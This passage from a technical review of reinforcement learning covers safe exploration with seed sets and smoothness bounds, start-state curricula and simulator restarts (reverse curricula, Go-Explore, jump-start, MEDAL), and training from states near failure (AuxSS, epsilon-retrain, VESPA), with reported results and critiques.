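The agent explores until its margins shrink to a target β, then pursues reward inside the safe set. Murali and colleagues prove that exploration ends after finitely many moves and that the final policy is then within 2β/(1 − γ) of the best policy confined to the safe set. The target β must exceed Lλ. Their experiments used L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, so the bound could not be smaller than 16, or 0.16 per step.

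Murali and colleagues tested their method in simulation on a 40-by-40 map of real Martian terrain. Slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe and covered a sixth of the map. Exploration with their method took 0.79 seconds of computing and caused no violations, while an earlier Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe state. They also report that their method marked 1,979 states as safe, against 674 for the earlier one, but the map has only 1,600 cells, so that comparison is unreliable.

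The new method's updates are faster, but it needs more exploration steps because it expands its safe set more cautiously. On a real rover, the extra driving could outweigh the savings in computation.

### Random transitions

The methods above assume that every move leads where the agent expects, but a rover on sand may slide. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows moves with random outcomes, provided that the agent knows the probability of each outcome. The seed must meet a stronger condition, called control invariance, which means that from each state in the seed, the agent has an action that is certain to keep it there.

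Shinde and colleagues look for states where some action has a positive chance of making progress towards the current safe set and no chance of leaving the states marked as safe. They then repeat the search using only the states that passed, until no more drop out. Requiring a fixed route back would be too strict, since any move on the route could go wrong. In a finite problem, an agent that never leaves the remaining states and always has a chance of returning will eventually return with probability 1, though it may take a very long time.

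Repeating the search matters because ruling out one state can make another fail. Suppose an agent on a ledge next to the hollow tries to drive back to cell 2. It succeeds 70% of the time and slides into the hollow the other 30%. The ledge passes the first search, because the hollow is safe in itself and the agent has a chance of returning. The hollow fails, because no action leads out of it. The second search excludes the hollow, so the ledge fails too.

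Reaching a new state also becomes harder. The agent can attempt a move only if every state where it might end up, including by overshooting its target, is safe and allows return.

Shinde and colleagues drop the return requirement when the state is continuous, such as an exact position, because tracking the safe set would take too much computation. The agent still checks that each state it enters is safe with high probability, but it may get stuck. If it does, the designer can let it narrow its confidence ranges by 1% at a time, down to a set minimum. This lets the agent enter more states but raises the chance that one of them is unsafe.

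When the state is continuous, a move between two safe points can also pass through unsafe ones. In this notation, a higher value is more dangerous. If both ends of a move of length d are exactly at the threshold, the danger between them can exceed it by at most Ld/2. The planner therefore lowers the threshold by Ld/2, where d is the length of the longest possible move.

### The joint limit of the safe region and the model

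Yang and colleagues consider the reverse problem, in which the agent knows which states are unsafe but not where its actions lead. For each state and action, its model lists every next state the agent has not yet ruled out. The *feasible zone* contains the state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever listed states its actions lead to.

The zone and the model limit each other, because the agent can only collect data inside the zone, and the zone can only grow when the model improves. The algorithm alternates between the two:

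1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try every state-action pair in the zone and record where it leads.
3. Use smoothness to rule out next states for pairs outside the zone. Similar actions in similar states must have similar results.

Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model's uncertainty never increases. In a finite problem, the process stops after finitely many rounds at what they call an *equilibrium*, where neither the zone nor the model can improve further. The final zone may be smaller than the truly safe one. They also prove that the zone cannot grow unless data from inside it rules out some next state outside it, which is why such methods need a smoothness assumption.

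Finding everything that smoothness rules out is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The practical version uses a simpler test that misses some cases. The agent remains safe but may stop before it reaches the true equilibrium.

In the first test, the agent controls the acceleration of a point on a line and has to keep its position and speed within bounds. The true value of L is 1.73. The designer gives the agent an exact model of a small region around the origin and a rough model elsewhere. No run broke the constraint, but the share of the truly safe zone that the agent found varied greatly.

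| Region with an exact model | L used by the agent | Share of the safe zone found |
|:--|--:|--:|
| The origin only | 1.73 | 0.04% |
| Radius 1 | 1.73 | 0.44% |
| Radius 2 | 1.73 | 100% |
| Radius 2 | 1.90 | 100% |
| Radius 2 | 2.00 | 1.08% |

An estimate of L that is 10% too high only slows exploration, while one that is 16% too high almost stops it. On a pendulum, the agent found between 3% and 63% of the safe zone, depending on the settings. A simulated unicycle found 96% of its safe zone even though its model was not exact in any region, because some states were far from the only obstacle and faced away from it.

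### Where the prior knowledge comes from

None of these algorithms produces its own seed or first model. Yang and colleagues suggest building the model from physics, with a range of plausible values for quantities such as mass and friction, or fitting a statistical model to existing data where the physics is unknown. Such data, and any recovery policy learned from it, has the same limits as demonstrations.

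Yang and colleagues point out that an agent with an inaccurate model stays safe if the model's worst-case prediction is at least as bad as what really happens. A model that wrongly adds friction might meet this condition for one manoeuvre but not for another, so the designer has to consider each kind of error separately.

The smoothness constant is harder to justify. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value of L and lowering it until exploration works, but never below the true value. The designer usually doesn't know the true value and can't infer it from the agent's progress. Lowering L enlarges the set of states that appear safe, whether or not they are, as the row of eight cells showed. Another option is to estimate L from the steepest changes in recorded data, but the estimate will be too low if the data miss a steeper cliff.

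In one version of Shinde and colleagues' method, a robot must push unknown containers around a table without tipping them over. Moving a container can also shrink the safe set, and with several containers the robot is no longer guaranteed to be able to return.

Finally, the safety value has to start falling before the agent reaches danger. Suppose that in the six-cell grid it is 1 in every ordinary cell and 0 in the pit, and the threshold is 0.5. Neighbouring cells can differ by 1, so L has to be at least 1. A reading of 1 at A is then consistent with a value of 0 in any neighbouring cell, so the agent cannot show that even B is safe. It stays at A forever unless the designer includes other cells in the seed.

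## Simulation experiments with start states chosen to speed up learning

Researchers have used simulator resets mainly to make learning faster. Most of their tasks have a *sparse reward*, which the agent receives only when it completes the task, as in the corridor of twenty steps. The proofs on policy gradients support starting in states that a good policy would visit, but the designer rarely knows which states those are. Researchers have therefore looked for useful start states near the goal, among states the agent has already visited, along demonstrations and among states that an earlier policy reaches.

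### Working backwards from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, begin training next to the goal and let the start states spread outwards as the agent improves. The designer supplies one state in which the task is complete. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Reset the simulator to a state from the current list and take 50 random actions. Add every state along the way to the list, and repeat until it has 10,000 states. Keep 200 of them at random.
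2. Add 100 useful start states from earlier rounds, so that the agent does not forget how to handle them.
3. Train the policy with TRPO on episodes that start in these 300 states.
4. Keep the states from which the agent succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. They form the next list.

The last step drops the states the agent has mastered and those still too hard for it. For a random policy in the corridor, this step would keep positions 18 to 20, where the policy succeeds between 12.5% and 50% of the time.

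But the algorithm could not find those positions by itself, because an agent in the corridor can only advance or quit. A random walk that starts near the goal never gets further away from it. Florensa and colleagues assume that random actions can lead from the goal to every relevant start state and back again, which is true of many assembly tasks. Because the algorithm reaches its start states by taking actions, they are all physically possible, whereas setting a robot arm's joints to random angles would often put the arm inside another object.

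They tested the method on two mazes and two tasks for a robot arm, which had to slide a ring onto a peg or turn a key in a lock. The task's own starts covered a wide area around the goal. When TRPO trained on those starts, it succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only when the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. With the reverse curriculum, the arm succeeded from many distant starts too. Leaving out the filter in step 4 slowed learning, but the method still did better than training with ordinary starts.

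Evenly spread starts can fail, as they did in one of the mazes. Early in training, only a few episodes reached the goal, and in some runs they all came from the same side. The network then learned to move in the same direction from everywhere in the maze.

*Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) avoids the random walks by placing each start state between a randomly drawn state and the goal. The distance from the goal grows on a fixed schedule, and the time limit grows in proportion, so early episodes are short.

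### One schedule or several

A fixed schedule can fail when different versions of a task need different numbers of easy starts. Suppose two versions get ten episodes each. One needs nine easy starts followed by one ordinary start, and the other needs one easy start followed by nine ordinary ones. Any schedule that gives both the same number of easy starts fails at least one. Aphale and Singh (2026) prove a general form of this result in *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*.

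Their solution gives every version its own sequence of start states, from almost finished to the ordinary start. Frequent success moves a version one step towards the ordinary start, and frequent failure moves it one step back. If neither happens for a long time, the algorithm tries a harder start.

They compared four ways of choosing start states, each with the same amount of training. The table gives the area under the success curve during training, so a higher number means the agent learned sooner or better. All tests used ordinary start states and versions of the task that the agent had not trained on.

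| Task | Ordinary starts only | One shared schedule | Random step of the ladder | One schedule per version |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Medium maze | 0.254 | 0.559 | 0.407 | 0.559 |
| Large maze | 0.019 | 0.230 | 0.137 | 0.245 |
| Several rooms | 0.000 | 0.614 | 0.440 | 0.633 |
| Door and key | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.363 | 0.300 |
| Lifting an object into the air | 0.002 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.840 |
| Picking and placing | 0.028 | 0.298 | 0.167 | 0.240 |

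Including easier start states mattered more than how the algorithm scheduled them. The shared schedule did best on the pick-and-place task, and random choice did best on the door-and-key task.

Separate schedules worked clearly better when the versions conflicted. In one test, the agent had to learn both to push an object and to place one on a shelf. It never learned to use the shelf with the shared schedule, but with separate schedules it succeeded 61% of the time. That figure fell to 12% when the algorithm could not move back to easier starts. Using one schedule for each of the two tasks worked even better, but this requires knowing which versions learn at a similar rate.

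### Start states designed in advance

A schedule may be unnecessary with enough computing power. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* describes OmniReset, which prepares a large set of start states in advance and samples from it uniformly throughout training. The set covers four situations: the arm is away from the object, the gripper is next to it, the gripper holds it in mid-air, or the object is at or near the goal.

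OmniReset reached high success rates on all its tasks, including inserting a peg and screwing in a table leg, in tests that always began with the arm away from the object. Three other methods, which had 100 successful demonstrations to learn from, made some progress when the object always started in nearly the same place, but struggled when it could start anywhere in a wide area. OmniReset also rewards the arm for approaching the object and moving it towards the goal, so its reward is not purely sparse.

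The agent still learned backwards, succeeding first from starts near the goal, although nothing in the training imposed that order. It needed many simulations running in parallel to learn the whole task. With fewer, it learned only to finish the task from near the goal. Policies that used camera images and were trained only in simulation succeeded on a real robot in 85% of attempts with the peg, 56% with the table leg and 15% with a drawer.

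Much simpler choices of start state can help in small problems such as MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* reports that PPO learned a better policy there when episodes began in random states for the first two million steps. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) found that restarting episodes at random times also sped up learning in MountainCar when rewards were sparse and hard to find. Restarting at fixed intervals can help more, but only if the interval is close to the right length.

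### Restarting from the agent's own past

An agent can also collect start states as it learns, without knowing where the goal is. Tavakoli and colleagues save visited states in a memory and compare three rules for choosing among them:

- *Uniform restart* gives every recent state the same chance.
- *Prioritised restart* favours states where the agent's value estimate was most wrong, measured by the size of r + γV(s′) − V(s).
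- *Episodic restart* keeps the episodes with the highest returns and starts in a random state from one of them.

Restarted episodes made up 10% of the training steps. With the first two rules, they lasted at most ten steps. A full-length ordinary episode lasted 1,000, so there were about eleven restarts for each one. PPO improved slightly on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot that is fairly easy to train, and much more on a humanoid. Uniform restarts did better than prioritised ones on the humanoid but slightly worse on HalfCheetah.

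The largest effect came from episodic restarts in a task where an arm throws a ball at a target. All 42 runs with restarts learned to hit the target almost half the time, while 80% of the runs without restarts learned nothing useful. But Tavakoli and colleagues included only the runs in which the ball hit the target by chance during the first 50,000 steps, about one in ten. The experiment therefore shows that restarts help an agent learn from a lucky success, but not that they make such a success more likely.

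A random sample of past states contains many near-duplicates. *Contrastive Initial State Buffer for Reinforcement Learning* (Messikommer, Song and Scaramuzza, 2023) instead groups states by what the agent can learn from them. After each policy update, the method estimates how much the value of each recent state has changed. A neural network learns to place the states whose value rose most close together and away from those whose value rose least. The algorithm then sorts recent states into 64 clusters and saves the four nearest the centre of each. The top and bottom of a staircase can share a cluster because both are useful for learning to climb.

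Four in five episodes began from a state saved in this memory. In simulated drone racing, nine of ten agents trained with the memory could complete a lap, compared with two of ten trained without it. While the drone was still failing at the last gate, most of the saved states were near that gate. A simulated four-legged robot earned an average reward of 10.90 with the memory and 9.21 without it. Saving random states gave 9.58, which is within the variation between runs. Two other simple rules, saving states with high estimated values and saving states near the end of earlier episodes, also performed poorly.

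*Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) instead keeps a fixed set of start poses and changes how often episodes start from each one, according to the agent's success in each part of the task. It criticises reverse curricula for needing a deterministic simulator or known backward dynamics. The method of Florensa and colleagues needs neither, but it needs resets and random actions that can lead in both directions.

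### Go-Explore's archive

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses saved states to find a solution before it trains a policy. It groups similar states into *cells*, for example by shrinking each screen image of a video game, and keeps one saved state per cell in an archive. It then repeats three steps:

1. Select a cell from the archive.
2. Return to it by restoring the saved state.
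3. Explore from there with random actions, and add any new cells to the archive.

Once the agent reaches the goal, imitation learning turns the successful sequence of actions into a policy. Saia (2025), in *Adaptive Restart Distributions for Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this approach set records on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two video games with very rare rewards.

Step 1 has many versions, and *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) compares several of them. The simplest picks a cell at random. Another picks each cell with probability proportional to 1/nᵅ, where n is the number of visits to that cell. With α = 1/2, if two cells have 100 visits each and a third has one, the third has an 83% chance of being picked. Other versions use knowledge of the particular game or ask a language model which state looks promising.

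*TopoExplore* (2026) looks for holes in the explored region and favours starting from cells around their edges until the agent has tried each of those cells often enough. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) scores a possible start state by the best reward any of its successors has earned, not their average. It adds a bonus that shrinks each time the agent explores from the state or any of its descendants.

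Saia points out that good cells often depend on hand-chosen features, such as the room number in a game. Random actions are also much less useful on a robot. A four-legged robot that cannot yet walk will rarely get anywhere by moving its joints at random, even from a promising state.

### Starting along a demonstration

A demonstration provides a path to the goal, so training can start from states near the end of that path and then from progressively earlier ones. Salimans and Chen did this in 2018 with one recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that such starts can reduce the amount of exploration from exponential to quadratic.

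In the corridor, if one success is enough to learn the right action at a position, an agent that works backwards needs two attempts per position on average, or 40 episodes for the whole corridor. A random policy that starts at the entrance succeeds about once in a million episodes. The total number of steps still grows with the square of the corridor's length, because each successful episode continues to the goal.

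Recent methods give exact rules for when to move the start state. In *DiscoDemo* (2026), each demonstration has a frontier, the earliest point at which episodes currently start. About half of the episodes on a demonstration start at the frontier, a quarter start one step later, and the share keeps halving with each further step. The frontier moves back towards the beginning of the demonstration when nine of the last ten episodes that started there have succeeded. Once it has reached the beginning in 10 of the 20 demonstrations, all episodes start from the task's own start states.

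An earlier method, RFCL, used the task's own starts only after the agent had solved every demonstration in this way, so one difficult demonstration could delay training. *FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) begins using them once the agent has solved the first demonstration. It chooses starts near the demonstrations more often, and favours starts from which the agent sometimes succeeds over those from which it always or never does.

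On 14 simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards, FlashRFCL reached an average success rate of almost 100% within an hour, using one demonstration per task. It did almost as well without the recorded actions, because the demonstration is useful mainly for its states. The person giving the demonstration can therefore control the robot differently from the agent.

Starting from recorded states can bias learning in games with hidden information by changing the training objective. A poker player, for example, guesses an opponent's cards partly from how the hand has gone so far. If training often starts in the middle of unusual hands, the agent may learn the wrong odds for ordinary play. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* reduces this bias by having the agent learn play from the added starts as a separate task alongside the real game.

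### Letting an earlier policy take the first steps

In jump-start methods, an old policy begins each episode and a new one takes over. The old policy reaches the new one's start state by acting, so these methods need only the ordinary reset. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the old policy, called the guide, acts for the first h steps. At first h is large, so the new policy makes only the last few decisions. h shrinks each time the combined policy performs well enough. In the corridor, the guide would at first walk the agent to position 20, later only to 19, and so on.

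The rule for reducing h needs careful tuning. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) tested a rule that reduces h when performance beats the previous best by a set margin, and the results depended heavily on that margin. Performance can drop if the guide hands over too early, and the new policy improves little if the guide hands over too late. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead randomly chooses how long the guide acts in each episode. Only the maximum length shrinks, so the new policy practises from early and late states at the same time.

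The states a guide reaches are not always the most useful ones to practise from. *RICE* (2024) uses an explanation method to identify which visited states were critical to an existing policy's result, then resets to a mixture of those states and ordinary starts. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) has the guide suggest actions early in training but never gives it control, so the start states don't change.

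### Learning to return without a reset

On a physical robot, even an ordinary reset may require a person, but agents usually learn much worse without resets. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found two reasons for this in simulation. A humanoid learning to stand up got stuck for a long time in a small set of poses that a reset would have moved it out of. Without resets to keep it near its start, a swimming robot drifted into more and more unfamiliar states.

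One solution is to train a second policy that brings the agent back between attempts. Early versions returned it to the task's ordinary start states. Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether other states would be better. They first ran a test with resets, in which a gripper had to move a mug to one of four coasters. Starting from states that an optimal policy visits led to faster learning than ordinary starts, and the final policy performed nearly 18% better when both were tested from ordinary starts. This agrees with the theory of the mismatch coefficient.

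Their method, MEDAL, uses 10 to 30 demonstrations as a substitute for the optimal policy. A classifier estimates the probability C(s) that a state s came from a demonstration and not from the return policy. The return policy receives the reward

r(s) = −log(1 − C(s))

which is about 0.1 when C is 0.1 and 2.3 when C is 0.9. It therefore learns to bring the agent to states like those in the demonstrations, some near the goal and some far from it. The two policies take turns, and the simulator resets only after hundreds of thousands of steps.

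The table gives the final performance on three tasks, averaged over five runs, where 1 is the maximum.

| Where attempts begin | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Wherever the last attempt ended | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Back at the task's own starts | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| In unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| In states that get harder as the agent improves | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
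| In states like the demonstrations (MEDAL) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary resets every few hundred steps | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the mug, all four return policies did better than ordinary resets. With the peg, only MEDAL learned anything without resets, and it still did much worse than training with resets. The robot can push the peg into places where it is hard to retrieve, and a reset solves that problem immediately.

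More recent systems often do not learn from scratch how to return to a start state. In *ReBound* (2026), a fixed controller with a model of the car brings it back after a collision, and the learning policy takes over only once the car has avoided further collisions for a set time. *ENPIRE* (2026) uses AI agents to move real robots directly to the start of the hardest part of a task, such as inserting a pin. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses vision-language models to run the whole cycle of practice without resets.

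### Counting steps and choosing test starts

A method can look faster because the comparison leaves out some of its steps. The reverse curriculum takes about 10,000 random steps per round to generate start states, but it also trains for 250,000 steps per round, so including them would change the totals by only 4%. Jump-start learning has a much larger overhead, because the guide has to take nineteen steps before the last decision in the corridor can be practised, while a reset takes none. MEDAL spends many of its steps on returning, and Sharma and colleagues count these too.

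Step counts leave out the work of recording demonstrations, training a guide or preparing OmniReset's start states, which is harder to compare. Choi and colleagues measure hours instead of steps, and they ran the older methods with far fewer parallel simulations to imitate the slower simulators those methods were designed for, so part of the difference in time comes from the hardware. In a fairer comparison, they also sped up one of the older methods in the same way as their own, and FlashRFCL was still the only method to approach 100% within an hour from a single demonstration.

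Most of these experiments test from the task's own starts, because success from easy starts would prove little about the real task. Florensa and colleagues could not sample such starts directly for the robot arm, so they generated test starts with long random walks from the goal. In the ring task, the ring was already on the peg in 14% of these starts. A policy trained from ordinary starts succeeded about 10% of the time, so it failed from some of the starts where the ring was already on the peg.

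The four-legged robot in the study by Messikommer and colleagues is an exception. Without a memory, the robot began every training episode in the middle of the map, but it was tested from the centre of each type of terrain. The memory let it start training episodes on terrain it would otherwise have had to walk to, which made training more like the tests. When the robot without a memory also trained from the centre of each terrain, it did almost as well as the robot that had the memory but started from the middle of the map. Adding the memory when training began from the terrain centres improved the results further.

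### Where restarts did not help

Saia tested restart memories with SAC, an actor-critic method that already reuses stored data. Tavakoli and colleagues had chosen PPO partly because it discards old data and so can benefit more from restarts. In Saia's version of HalfCheetah, restarts gave a small early advantage that mostly disappeared by the end of training. The task has no hard-to-reach states, and every step gives useful feedback.

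Every restart method finished below plain SAC when an arm had to move a cube to a target that changed in every episode. Saia suggests that the memory favoured states in which the cube was close to an earlier target, which doesn't help once the target has moved.

The results were mixed for a four-legged robot in a maze, where SAC also received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Only the memory that kept its states diverse and favoured those with high rewards led to consistently high success. Uniform restarts, following the rule of Tavakoli and colleagues, succeeded about 20% of the time, hardly better than no restarts. Two other methods chose very similar start states but succeeded 41% and 63% of the time. Saia could not explain the difference, and with five runs per method, some of it may be luck.

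Adding badly chosen start states can make performance worse. Saia gave plain SAC two extra start positions in the same maze, and it performed worse than with the ordinary start alone. The robot spent most of its time near the new positions without learning how to get from one part of the maze to another. Each restart also put it in its default pose with zero velocity, unlike how it would normally arrive there.

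Restarting along the robot's first successful route helped in one version and caused sudden drops in performance in most of the others. Saia drew start states from the whole route as soon as the robot found it, and suggests that moving the start gradually along the route might be more stable.

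## Simulation experiments with start states close to failure

The methods in the previous section choose start states from which the agent can learn to succeed. A simulator can also start episodes just before a failure. Once an agent is fairly good, it rarely fails, so ordinary training gives it little practice at avoiding the remaining failures, and these barely affect its average return.

These failures can be very rare. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked six policies that all had nearly the maximum return. One failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million randomly drawn start states. At that rate, another million episodes from ordinary starts would have about an 11% chance of including the failure even once. If half of those episodes began a few steps before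 the failure, the agent would practise avoiding it 500,000 times.

An agent has to fail often for this method to work, so all the experiments below trained their agents in simulation. They differ in how they find dangerous states and in how long before the failure each episode starts.

### Starts whose episodes end early

An episode that ends early is often a sign of danger, and it costs nothing to record. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, use this signal in a method called AuxSS. It starts every training episode in a state from an expert's demonstration and gives each of these states a weight. The chance of starting in a state is proportional to its weight. After an episode that began in state i and lasted L steps, the weight becomes

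w(i) = max[ (H − L)/H, δ ]

where H is the maximum length of an episode and δ is a small minimum that keeps every state in use. With H = 500, a start from which the agent crashes after 50 steps gets a weight of 0.9, and one from which it survives for 450 steps gets 0.1. All weights begin at 1, which encourages the agent to try each state at least once. The method also moves the weights of neighbouring states towards the new value, because a state beside a dangerous one is probably dangerous too.

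The weights change with the current policy. When the agent learns to survive from a state, episodes that start there get longer and the state's weight falls. If the agent later forgets, the weight rises again. However, the formula does not account for why an episode ended, so if reaching the goal also ends an episode, a start state right next to the goal keeps a high weight long after the agent has mastered it.

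Mehra and colleagues tested AuxSS on Lava Bridge, a maze in which a narrow passage between pits of lava joins two large areas. Entering the lava ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward or penalty only when it enters the lava or reaches the goal. They ran each method with 25 random seeds for 300,000 steps. The expert data consisted of 500 recorded steps from three demonstrations, and AuxSS drew its start states from a random 150 of those steps.

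SAC, the actor-critic method that Saia used, did not learn to reach the goal in that time. AuxSS learned faster than both jump-start learning and a version of SAC that kept the expert's data in its memory, and it matched or beat them even when they had 7,500 expert steps. It also did better when tested from start states unlike the task's own. However, neither of those two methods could reset to chosen states, so the comparison partly measures the value of resets.

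A fairer test keeps the resets and the demonstrations and changes only how the method chooses among the states. Choosing uniformly was far slower than AuxSS, and so was starting near the goal and gradually spreading out. A third rule estimated once, before training, how often random actions from each state led into the lava within four steps, and it favoured the most dangerous states throughout training. This rule learned even faster than AuxSS at first, because AuxSS has to discover the dangerous states by trying them. Later the rule's policy became less robust, because its weights still reflected the danger to an untrained agent.

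This is good evidence that danger was a useful guide in Lava Bridge, but it comes from a single maze that suits the idea. Every route to the goal passes the lava, so even a good policy has to visit the dangerous states. By practising there, the agent learns to reach the goal as well as to avoid the lava. AuxSS also starts the agent only in states that the expert visited, so if the expert kept well away from some hazard, the agent never starts next to it.

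### Starts around earlier violations

An agent can instead build up a list of dangerous states from its own mistakes. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, assume that the environment reports a cost whenever the agent breaks a rule, for example by hitting an obstacle. Their method works as follows:

1. When the agent breaks the rule, take the state one step earlier. Put a small interval around each of the numbers that describe it, such as a distance reading. Together the intervals form a box, which Marzari and colleagues call a *retrain area*.
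2. Compare the new area with the stored ones. If every interval in it starts and ends within 0.03 of the matching interval in a stored area, merge the two into the smallest box that contains both.
3. Begin the next episode in a random state from a random stored area with probability ε, and in an ordinary start state otherwise.
4. Lower ε steadily from 1 to a chosen minimum.

For example, suppose a single distance reading describes the state. The areas [0.03, 0.08] and [0.05, 0.10] are similar enough to merge into [0.03, 0.10]. A third area, [0.07, 0.12], stays separate because its lower end is 0.04 above the merged area's lower end. Merging keeps the list short and stops the most frequent kind of violation from dominating it.

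The boxes are based on the assumption that states near a violation are dangerous too. Marzari and colleagues doubted this for a power grid, where a small change can have large effects, so there they restarted from the exact recorded states.

The experiments tested the method on four tasks. Two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and HalfCheetah, had to run without exceeding a speed limit. A wheeled robot had to reach targets without hitting obstacles, and a controller had to meet demand on a power grid without overloading it. Each method had 50 runs per task, far more than is usual in this field.

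The table shows the share of training steps in which the agent violated its constraint, for versions of PPO and TRPO with an adjustable Lagrangian penalty.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Navigation | Power grid |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| PPO | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| PPO with ε-retrain | 0.04 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| TRPO | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| TRPO with ε-retrain | 0.25 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

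The constraint is a limit on total cost, set at 25 for the running robots. HalfCheetah could therefore run too fast at times and still have a share of 0. It must have run too fast at least occasionally, or the method would have had no retrain areas to start from.

The effect of ε-retrain was very large for the speed limits, small for navigation and harmful for the power grid. Part of the harm may come from how violations were measured. An agent with ε-retrain begins many episodes close to failure, so it can spend more of its training in violation than an equally good agent with ordinary starts. As in the earlier averaging example, a constraint cost measured from one mix of starts does not apply to another. The improvement on Hopper is more impressive for the same reason, since the agent achieved it from harder starts.

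By the end of training, every method met its limits. On the running tasks, the agents without ε-retrain had higher returns. Marzari and colleagues suggest that breaking the limit more often during training had let those agents explore more. On the power grid, the agents with ε-retrain had more violations during training and ended up managing the grid better. The method therefore reduced violations in three of the four tasks, but agents with fewer violations during training did not reliably end up with better policies.

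They also used a verifier, a program that proves properties of a neural network, to check the final navigation policies. For each of three retrain areas, it computed the share that would lead each policy to collide. In the most difficult area, the share was 0.59% for ordinary PPO and 0.22% for PPO with ε-retrain. Across all algorithms and areas, ε-retrain had the lower share in 10 of 12 comparisons. But the three areas came from the training of ε-retrain agents, so the check covers only the kind of place where those agents had practised.

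### What the improvement guarantee covers

TRPO is based on a theorem that limits how much an update can hurt. If the new policy stays close to the old one, its return is at least

predicted return − C × (largest change in the policy in any state)

where C is a constant that depends on the problem. An update whose predicted gain exceeds the second term cannot make the policy worse. Marzari and colleagues prove that the same bound holds with ε-retrain, but for a different return:

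J_mix(π) = (1 − ε) J_ordinary(π) + ε J_areas(π)

J_ordinary is the average return from ordinary start states, and J_areas is the average return from the retrain areas. Suppose ε is 0.5 and an update raises J_areas by 4 but lowers J_ordinary by 2. J_mix rises by 1, so the guarantee holds even though the agent has become worse at the real task. This is a bias in the sense that the objective has changed.

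The difference would disappear if ε fell to zero, because J_mix would then equal J_ordinary. Marzari and colleagues tried minimum ε values of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and used 0.5, which worked best. Half of the episodes therefore still began in retrain areas at the end of training.

The guarantee is also about reward, and it covers violations only to the extent that the reward penalises them. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the theory behind it does not hold for most practical algorithms with neural networks. The case for ε-retrain therefore depends on its experiments.

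In one of those experiments, Marzari and colleagues trained navigation policies in simulation and transferred them to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. They tested the policies in situations chosen to be difficult, including some where they blocked part of the robot's distance sensor. The policy trained with ε-retrain took a longer, safer route, while the one trained with plain TRPO drove straight ahead and collided. They do not give the number of trials, so this shows that such a policy can work on hardware but not how often it does.

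### Before the point of no return

ε-retrain goes back only one step before a violation. This can be enough for a speed limit, since a robot that is about to exceed it may only need to push less hard. It is too late for a heavy vehicle heading towards a wall.

In Racetrack, a grid game that researchers often use as a test problem, it is easy to calculate how long before a crash the car must start to be able to avoid it. The car can change its speed, measured in cells per step, by at most one each step. At a speed of 4 in a narrow, straight corridor, it needs six free cells to stop, because it covers 3, then 2, then 1 while braking. If it does not brake, it has at most three free cells left one step before the crash, so no action can then keep it from hitting the wall. It has to start two or three steps before the crash for its actions to make a difference.

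If an episode starts too late for the agent to avoid the crash, all actions lead to the same result. The advantage of each action is then zero, so the policy gradient does not favour any of them. Such episodes can still train a value function to give the state a low value, which helps the agent avoid it when it starts further away. If an episode starts much too early, the agent may turn off before it gets near the danger.

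König and colleagues also consider states in which the violation has already happened poor places to start, so their method starts a set number of steps earlier. For CartPole, they tried 2, 6, 10 and 14 steps with policies they kept out of the main experiment, and chose 10. The right distance depends on how quickly the agent can change course. In Racetrack, a car at a speed of 8 needs 28 free cells to stop and has to start four or five steps before the crash.

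### Starts from a verifier's counterexamples

AuxSS and ε-retrain detect a danger only after the agent has encountered it. VESPA instead uses a verifier to search for failures, including ones the agent might never reach by chance during training.

The policy has to be a *decision tree*, which chooses an action by asking a series of questions such as whether the pole's angle is above a certain value. Each possible set of answers corresponds to a box of states in which the policy always takes the same action. This makes the policy much easier to verify than a neural network. VESPA repeats three steps:

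1. **Verify.** Take the set of all permitted start states and cut it into pieces, so that the policy takes a single action in each. Use the equations of motion to calculate where each piece goes in one step, then cut the results again. Continue until a piece leaves the safe region or the time limit is reached.
2. **Trace back.** Take the part of the piece that left the safe region and reverse the recorded actions to find where it was several steps earlier.
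3. **Retrain.** Train the policy with PPO, starting half of the episodes in the regions from step 2 and half in ordinary start states. Every region has the same chance of selection, however small it is.

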